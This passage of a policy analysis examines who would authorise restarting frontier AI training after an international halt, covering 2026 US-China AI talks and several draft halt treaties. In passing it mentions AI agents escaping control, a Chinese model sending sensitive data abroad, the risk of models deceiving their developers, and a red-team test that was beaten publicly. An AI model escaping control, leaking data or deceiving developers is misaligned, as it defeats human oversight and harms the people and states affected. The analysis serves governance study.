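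A workable halt would therefore have to cover the activities that governments have so far kept out of AI agreements. This seems to be the best argument for expecting them to treat a restart as a security matter, and it depends more on what the treaty would have to control than on how officials describe AI.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Talks between Washington and Beijing show how the two governments decide which AI questions are security matters. On 20 September 2026, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Brown reports that their discussions covered AI agents that escape control, as well as criminals or terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed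 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for incidents. The dialogue was named after Trump's preferred term for AI.

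The fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each government would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

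Kratsios set a limit on the dialogue almost at once, writing that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

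The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced two general understandings. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought AI should have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

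Both governments had promised an exchange on AI by November, but the reports from Shenzhen describe only a conversation of about an hour between the presidents. That may have been the promised exchange, since Yonhap had thought the fact sheet probably referred to the leaders' meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

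| Subject | Who has handled it | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Testing methods and incident alerts | Bessent and He Lifeng, alongside trade talks | Agreement to exchange information, with few public details |
| Use of AI in major military operations | Trump and Xi | General understanding that a human must be involved |
| Advanced AI chips | The US government alone | New American restrictions, outside the AI dialogue |
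| Slowing or stopping training | No joint forum | No commitment |

### Who speaks for each side

Bessent has led the talks for the United States, and He Lifeng was his counterpart in September. China's Commerce Ministry described the September talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations (秦, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The two teams were then in their eighth round of trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) likewise presented AI as part of the economic consultations.

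China has been less clear about who will lead later sessions. On 8 October a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

When the United States and China held talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese one. By 2026, finance and trade officials were handling much the same subject, although AI had become far more capable. This suggests that governments do not classify AI only by how dangerous it is.

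But they may still see AI as more than an ordinary economic issue. The US treasury secretary also enforces sanctions and chairs the committee that screens foreign investment for threats to national security. The choice may have been mostly a matter of convenience, since Bessent and He had already worked together in the trade talks. Bessent also said that the incidents he wanted to report were ones that could affect national security.

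In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, separate from the channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with a military AI system could fall under both arrangements, and officials would be classifying it as a military matter or an AI incident by choosing which one to use.

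### China's stated position

China's official documents express more support for international institutions than American statements do. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also called for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and for AI to remain under human control. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 backed the UN scientific panel, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

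These documents do not offer to let outsiders decide what China may train. The 2023 initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty and for every country's equal right to develop AI. It also opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to obstruct other countries, a clear reference to American chip controls. In a body built on these principles, governments would probably negotiate and experts would advise them.

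China also treats AI as a security matter at home. Official lists of national security fields include AI, along with food, ecology and data. In September 2026 China's spy chief warned that hostile forces could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability, according to Brown. Such a broad security label is a weak guide to who will handle a decision, since China's civilian ministries regulate food safety and negotiate on the environment.

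In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A halt would probably be easier to propose in Xi's terms than in Trump's, but this difference may matter less for the restart. Xi could endorse a UN institution in general and still refuse to let it delay Chinese training while American laboratories prepared to resume.

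### Measuring models and permitting training

Governments have been more willing to let others help test AI models than to let them decide which models are allowed. The United States and China discuss how to test models, but neither has offered the other a say over what its laboratories train. European scientists can raise an alarm about a model, but the European Commission decides what to do. Under the American bills, officials would evaluate models and the government could block them. After a halt, a panel might therefore run the agreed tests and publish the results, while presidents decided whether the results were good enough to restart training.

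Governments can more easily accept measurement as a technical matter because a result does not oblige anyone to act on it. A government that dislikes a finding can dispute the method or wait for another test. Leaders may even want an independent finding to protect themselves from blame. A president who approved a restart that went wrong could show that experts had supported it, and one who refused could blame the experts for the delay.

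Permission to restart training would determine when each side's laboratories could compete again, and probably how much computing they could use. Both governments would have to live with the consequences. Eisenhower, Khrushchev and Kennedy had scientific advice on the nuclear test moratorium, but they made the main decisions themselves. It is hard to imagine their successors leaving a similar decision on frontier AI to a standards agency.

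National regulators could still have a large role once heads of government had agreed to restart frontier training. They would decide which companies met the conditions. A body like the one in the American bills might license individual training runs, check each laboratory's security and suspend companies that broke the rules. This work might look much more like ordinary industrial regulation than the decision to restart would.

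Someone has to choose the tests, which is the weak point of this split. If the panel could demand proof that a model would never deceive its developers, perhaps no model would pass. If it only had to check that a model refused a list of dangerous requests, nearly every laboratory could be ready within weeks. A government that wanted an early restart would press for the easier test. In 1959, the seismologists' governments had a similar stake in which explosions counted. Measurement would remain technical only if leaders had settled the main thresholds first.

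Governments could also start treating measurement as a security matter again, because evidence that a model is dangerous may be too dangerous to show a rival. The two countries could share test methods but not results, which is roughly what Bessent described in November. That would be enough for a dialogue, but an international panel could not certify a restart without seeing the results.

So the split is probably a better description of what governments would accept than of what would work. They have agreed to discuss tests when nothing depended on the results. If a test could delay American training by a year, officials who now see it as a scientific exercise might start to see it as something other countries could use against the United States.

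### What would change the classification

A narrow lead would make governments more likely to treat a restart as a security matter. Suppose one country's models are 12 months ahead and both countries progress at the same speed. A rival that secretly restarts three months early is still nine months behind. If the lead is two months, the same violation puts the rival one month ahead. Leaders would then worry about the exact date of a restart and be reluctant to let a technical panel set it.

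Governments might treat a restart as a security matter even if one country had a wide lead, since the country behind could see it as the start of permanent inferiority. Bessent has described Chinese models as 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones, but thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right, American officials could worry about how close China's models are and Chinese officials about their chip industry, which would give both a reason to treat a restart as a security matter.

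Military use would have a similar effect, especially if armed forces relied on the same general-purpose models as everyone else. The understanding Bessent described would keep a person involved in major operations, but it does not limit how capable the AI used in them can be. If generals expected the next model to improve their planning or cyber operations, they would want a say in when training resumed. A restart limited to medical or scientific models might be easier to leave to civilian regulators, if inspectors could confirm the limit.

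A serious AI accident could make governments more or less likely to treat restarting training as a security matter. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency passes on warnings. They treated an accident at a civilian plant as a shared problem and gave a technical body a useful job, but they kept their authority over whether reactors could run.

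An AI accident might have the same result if both governments could see what had happened. Brown reports Bessent's view that one incident had already helped change minds in Beijing, when Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. But if a model broke into another country's power grid by mistake, the break-in could look exactly like an attack. The government that owned the model would have to explain itself quickly, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe the explanation. If the rival didn't believe it, it would probably treat the next training run as preparation for another attack.

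If the parties raised the compute ceiling in small steps, and several steps passed without an accident or a sudden military advantage, leaders might eventually lose interest in approving each one and leave increases below an agreed size to regulators. There would be no such record at the first restart, and the record might be a poor guide to a much larger step later.

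## Who decides on restarting in draft agreements to halt AI

People who want to halt frontier AI mostly expect governments to decide on restarting it too. If the governments cannot agree, the halt would continue under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues but end under Finke's proposal.

### Two governments and a technical body

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to build superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people). They think a halt might have to last decades. In their November 2025 draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, test models and maintain the technical limits.

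The council would act only by consensus, so the existing rules would stay if either government rejected a change. Either government could also veto the technical body's decisions. The council would appoint the body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them early. A recall would presumably also need consensus, so neither government could dismiss a director-general on its own, though either could block a second term.

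The consensus rule also covers challenge inspections, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory by withholding consent, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no vote on the inspection. The draft partly makes up for this veto by giving both countries all the technical body's information, so that each can do its own checking.

If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could act alone and immediately change the training ceiling, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

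This time limit could weaken the halt. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, after five years a training run at the same ceiling could achieve what would take 243 times as much computation with today's methods. The draft's research restrictions should slow that progress but might not stop it. If the technical body lowered the ceiling to compensate, one government could restore the old one by withholding its approval for thirty days, and models trained under it could keep getting more capable.

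The draft also does not limit the emergency power to tightening restrictions. A director-general who feared that a country outside the agreement was about to overtake its members could apparently raise the ceiling for a month. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 of them could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ in thirty days, about 260 times the ceiling. But a separate rule on individual training runs would make a temporarily higher ceiling hard to exploit.

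### One training run or the general ceiling

Every run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The laboratory would have to show the technical body its code and data and could use only techniques on the body's approved list.

The technical body would have more authority once a run had started. If monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could pause the run until it considered it safe to continue. A government that discovered a run above the ceiling would have to stop it, and the run could resume only with the body's approval. In these cases experts would decide subject to a veto (rung 4 on the ladder set out earlier). But the draft does not stop a government from using its veto on behalf of its own laboratories, so the United States could apparently overrule an order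 to pause an American run.

The draft is less clear about who could raise the ceiling for everyone. Its articles let the technical body change the thresholds unless either council member vetoes the change, but its commentary describes the agreement as resistant to pressure because relaxing the thresholds requires consensus. Either government could block an increase under both versions. The versions differ when a government does nothing, perhaps because its agencies disagree or a new president has not taken a position. The ceiling would then rise under the articles, because the technical body's decision stands until someone vetoes it, but not under the commentary, because the council has to agree first.

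Raising the ceiling would not restart training by itself, because inspectors from both countries would still have to approve each large run. A government that had allowed the increase could still refuse individual runs. The draft's first article also bans superintelligence outright, so building it would require an amendment, which again needs the council's consensus.

Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, and any amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed to it. If the United States and China decided to restart, Japan and France would have no vote, although they would face the same dangers.

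Changing a number in a technical annex could therefore matter a great deal. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set strict ceilings on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The technical body could multiply the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft by a thousand and still be within the range that other advocates of limits have suggested.

### An agreement that ends by default

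Finke looked for precedents in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None of them sets criteria that would end the whole agreement once met, so a halt that ended when AI became safe enough would be new. Their exit clauses mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose. Some agreements also have a fixed term. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, for example, was to last 15 years, with possible five-year extensions.

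Finke judges possible conditions for loosening a halt by four criteria, in descending order of importance: accuracy (how well a condition tracks the actual danger), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability, and precedent. Finke bases this order on assumptions about governments, not evidence of their preferences. The assumptions are that governments fear AI about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and that they expect large economic gains from AI.

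Finke argues that states would care less about sovereignty if they believed more strongly in the danger of AI, because fear of nuclear war led them to accept inspections they would otherwise have found too intrusive. This is plausible for inspections, but the Soviet response to the Baruch Plan suggests that fear may not persuade states to hand decisions to an international body.

Finke expects governments to be less likely to join if an expert council has power over the restart, because they would see that as a limit on their sovereignty. One government might worry most about unemployment while the council concentrated on AI systems escaping control. Or all the governments might be willing to take more risk than the council. Better evidence would not settle either disagreement, because the governments and the experts would want different things.

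Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the parties' approval, which should prevent the organization from making them too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Any party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

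The organization would start on rung 3, since it could only recommend conditions. But Finke also proposes that it determine whether the parties had met the conditions they accepted. If that finding alone could raise the ceiling, the organization would have real authority, on terms that governments had approved.

The recommended agreement is weakest in the fifth year. Finke assumes that China and all the NATO countries have signed, so more than 30 governments might have to agree on the conditions or an extension. If they accepted neither, the halt would end without any finding that training was safe. A government that wanted an early restart could reject every proposal and wait. Finke ranks accuracy first and rates a fixed time limit low on it, yet the agreement falls back on a time limit whenever the parties disagree.

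Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could have the power to accept the conditions. That would make deadlock less likely, but the remaining countries would lose their say, as they would under Scher and colleagues' draft.

### A prohibition with nobody to lift it

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a much shorter proposal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures.

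It does not name anyone to certify that either condition has been met. A government could ask a national academy, a UN panel or a polling company, and each might give a different answer. It is also unclear whether American support would be enough if most people in China objected. The conditions are only minimum requirements, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both had been met.

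*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a blog post by one of the signatories, describes the argument that followed the statement. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves superintelligence safe, because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. He also thought enforcing such a ban would require a global organization with essentially unchecked power. The physicist Max Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

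Tegmark's reply is a fair defence of a public appeal, but it would not be enough for a treaty, because American and Chinese officials could each find scientists who supported their government's position, much as the seismologists of 1959 split along national lines.

Whether Ball's concern about unchecked power applies depends on the agreement's design. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, two governments could veto the central body's decisions. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its Plan A scenario in July 2026. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the scenario, describes the United States and China sending auditors to each other's data centres so that each government can check on the other.

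### How the three proposals rate as law

Scher and colleagues' halt rates about [O,P,d] overall on the legalization scale, but its restart provisions are less precise, at about [O,-,d]. The procedure would bind the parties, but the draft contains only suggestions about when the danger would be low enough to restart. One suggestion is a cautious international AI project under global monitoring.

Finke's restart rules would begin at about [O,p,d]. The dates are exact, but the parties would not yet have written the safety conditions. The code could rise to [O,P,D] if the parties later agreed on exact conditions and let the new organization's finding raise the ceiling automatically.

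The superintelligence statement is [-,-,-] because it binds nobody, sets no measurable standard and gives no institution a role. A treaty that adopted its wording unchanged would be [O,-,-]. The parties would be bound to wait for a scientific consensus, but each would decide for itself whether one existed.

### Ways to lower the sovereignty cost

States can always take back the decision by unanimous consent, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke cites, lets the parties end a treaty that way at any time. Even an expert body on rung 5 could not lawfully stop a restart that every government wanted. Its authority would matter when governments disagreed, so the most important difference between the designs below is what happens in a deadlock.

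| Design | What a state keeps | What it gives up | If governments deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts certify criteria agreed beforehand | A say in writing the criteria | A vote when the results arrive | Training resumes if the experts certify it, and otherwise the halt continues |
| An expert finding stands unless states vote it down | A chance to object before a deadline | The power to block a finding by doing nothing | The finding stands, unless a single objection can defeat it |
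| The halt expires automatically | Freedom to train after a known date | The power to prolong the halt alone | The halt ends, whether or not training is safe |
| States may withdraw | The final say over their own training | Freedom during the notice period, and possibly their chips | The existing rule continues until a state leaves |

#### Criteria agreed beforehand

The Iran deal's first trigger worked because inspectors could count centrifuges. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether frontier training is safe, and Finke expects easily verified conditions to be less accurate.

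Finke describes a test that shows the problem. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. Many succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none on all ten. When the developers then opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat all ten cases within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its trigger would have raised the ceiling based on a safeguard that soon failed in public.

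Counting accidents would be simpler, but a government or company that wanted to prolong the halt could cause some. A database that Finke cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the letter of any criterion rather than its purpose.

Criteria can also be too strict. Governments might require a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, but many developers treat such proofs as unachievable. If the developers are right, the experts could never certify a restart, and governments would again have to negotiate one themselves.

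Experts could more easily apply criteria for keeping the ceiling up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes regular expert panels to revise the ceiling as algorithms improve. The panels could adjust it whenever a model reached a given score on broad ability tests with less computing than earlier models. This would help keep the ceiling from becoming less restrictive over time, but it would not establish how capable a model could safely be.

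#### A finding that stands unless states reject it

A council of only two governments must give both of them a veto or neither. If one objection defeats the finding, either government can block it by objecting openly and on time. If both must object to defeat it, one government might have to accept a restart it considers disastrous. A larger council could decide by majority, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to let other countries outvote it on a restart.

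The rule would be more useful for findings of danger. In the earlier model of vetoes and delegation, governments had more reason to make experts' refusals binding than their clearances. A treaty could therefore keep a lower ceiling in force until both governments voted to reverse it, but still require both to approve a higher one. In Scher and colleagues' draft, emergency changes instead lapse unless the council approves them.

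Reversing that default would protect the halt during a deadlock, but a government could abuse the new rule. If the technical body tightened the limit after a false alarm, the country that was behind in AI could refuse to lift the restriction and keep its rival's laboratories idle. The leading country might then try to stop the technical body from tightening the limit at all. Making each tightening expire after a year unless experts renewed it would reduce this danger, but would give the experts still more power.

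#### Automatic expiry

A government may be more willing to join a halt with a known end date, because it knows its rival cannot prolong the halt forever. But Finke warns that developers who expect a halt to lapse could use the time before it ends to prepare for a burst of development, and that lobbying would concentrate on the renewal decision. The end of the halt could be more dangerous than the situation that led to it, especially if chips had been accumulating for years.

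In the earlier example, a safe restart gains 10 units and an unsafe one loses 100. With those values, ending the halt by default is better than keeping it only if the chance of disaster is below one in eleven. A government that thinks the danger is greater should prefer that the halt continue in a deadlock, provided it would hold.

A halt might not hold for long. In Gan's model, as compute grows, a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner, so deterring one takes more and more monitoring. In the main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, still well short of Finke's five years, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. These numbers depend on assumed payoffs and an assumed six-month lead, but they suggest that a treaty of unlimited duration may fail long before its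 experts are satisfied.

Plan A is meant to avoid both an indefinite halt and a sudden end to one. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, a long halt would probably collapse if the two countries did nothing with the time. Tensions over Ukraine helped undo the New START nuclear treaty, which expired in 2026. Hidden chips also threaten a halt, though the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

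In the scenario, the United States and China raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems that match the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment before resuming development around 2040. Raising the ceiling together would reduce the fear that one side was gaining from each step. But the two countries would still have to agree to end the pause, and the scenario assumes an unusually wise American government. The writer would also wait until 2100 if the AI systems advised that they needed that long, so part of the expert judgment on when to resume would come from the systems being restricted.

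#### Withdrawal rights

The right to leave lets a government accept a decision-making body it does not fully trust. Finke's four-month notice period is roughly the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, so the signatories should have time to respond if a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up. If no outside country could acquire that many chips, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

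Because the others could give notice on the same day, one government's exit could lead to a general restart four months later. Even the threat to leave might make the others accept a higher ceiling.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sabotage or military force. As written, these terms would prevent a state from restarting training by leaving the agreement.

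This would be hard to enforce against a great power, because a government that left out of distrust for the other members would be unlikely to let them dismantle its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As a stronger option, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters.

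Such switches would work without the cooperation of a state leaving the agreement. But a rival could use them in an unrelated crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, and a government that accepted them would give up far more than one that let experts raise a compute ceiling. Without them, a government stuck in a long deadlock under Scher and colleagues' draft could not lawfully resume training, but it would still have the chips to do so.
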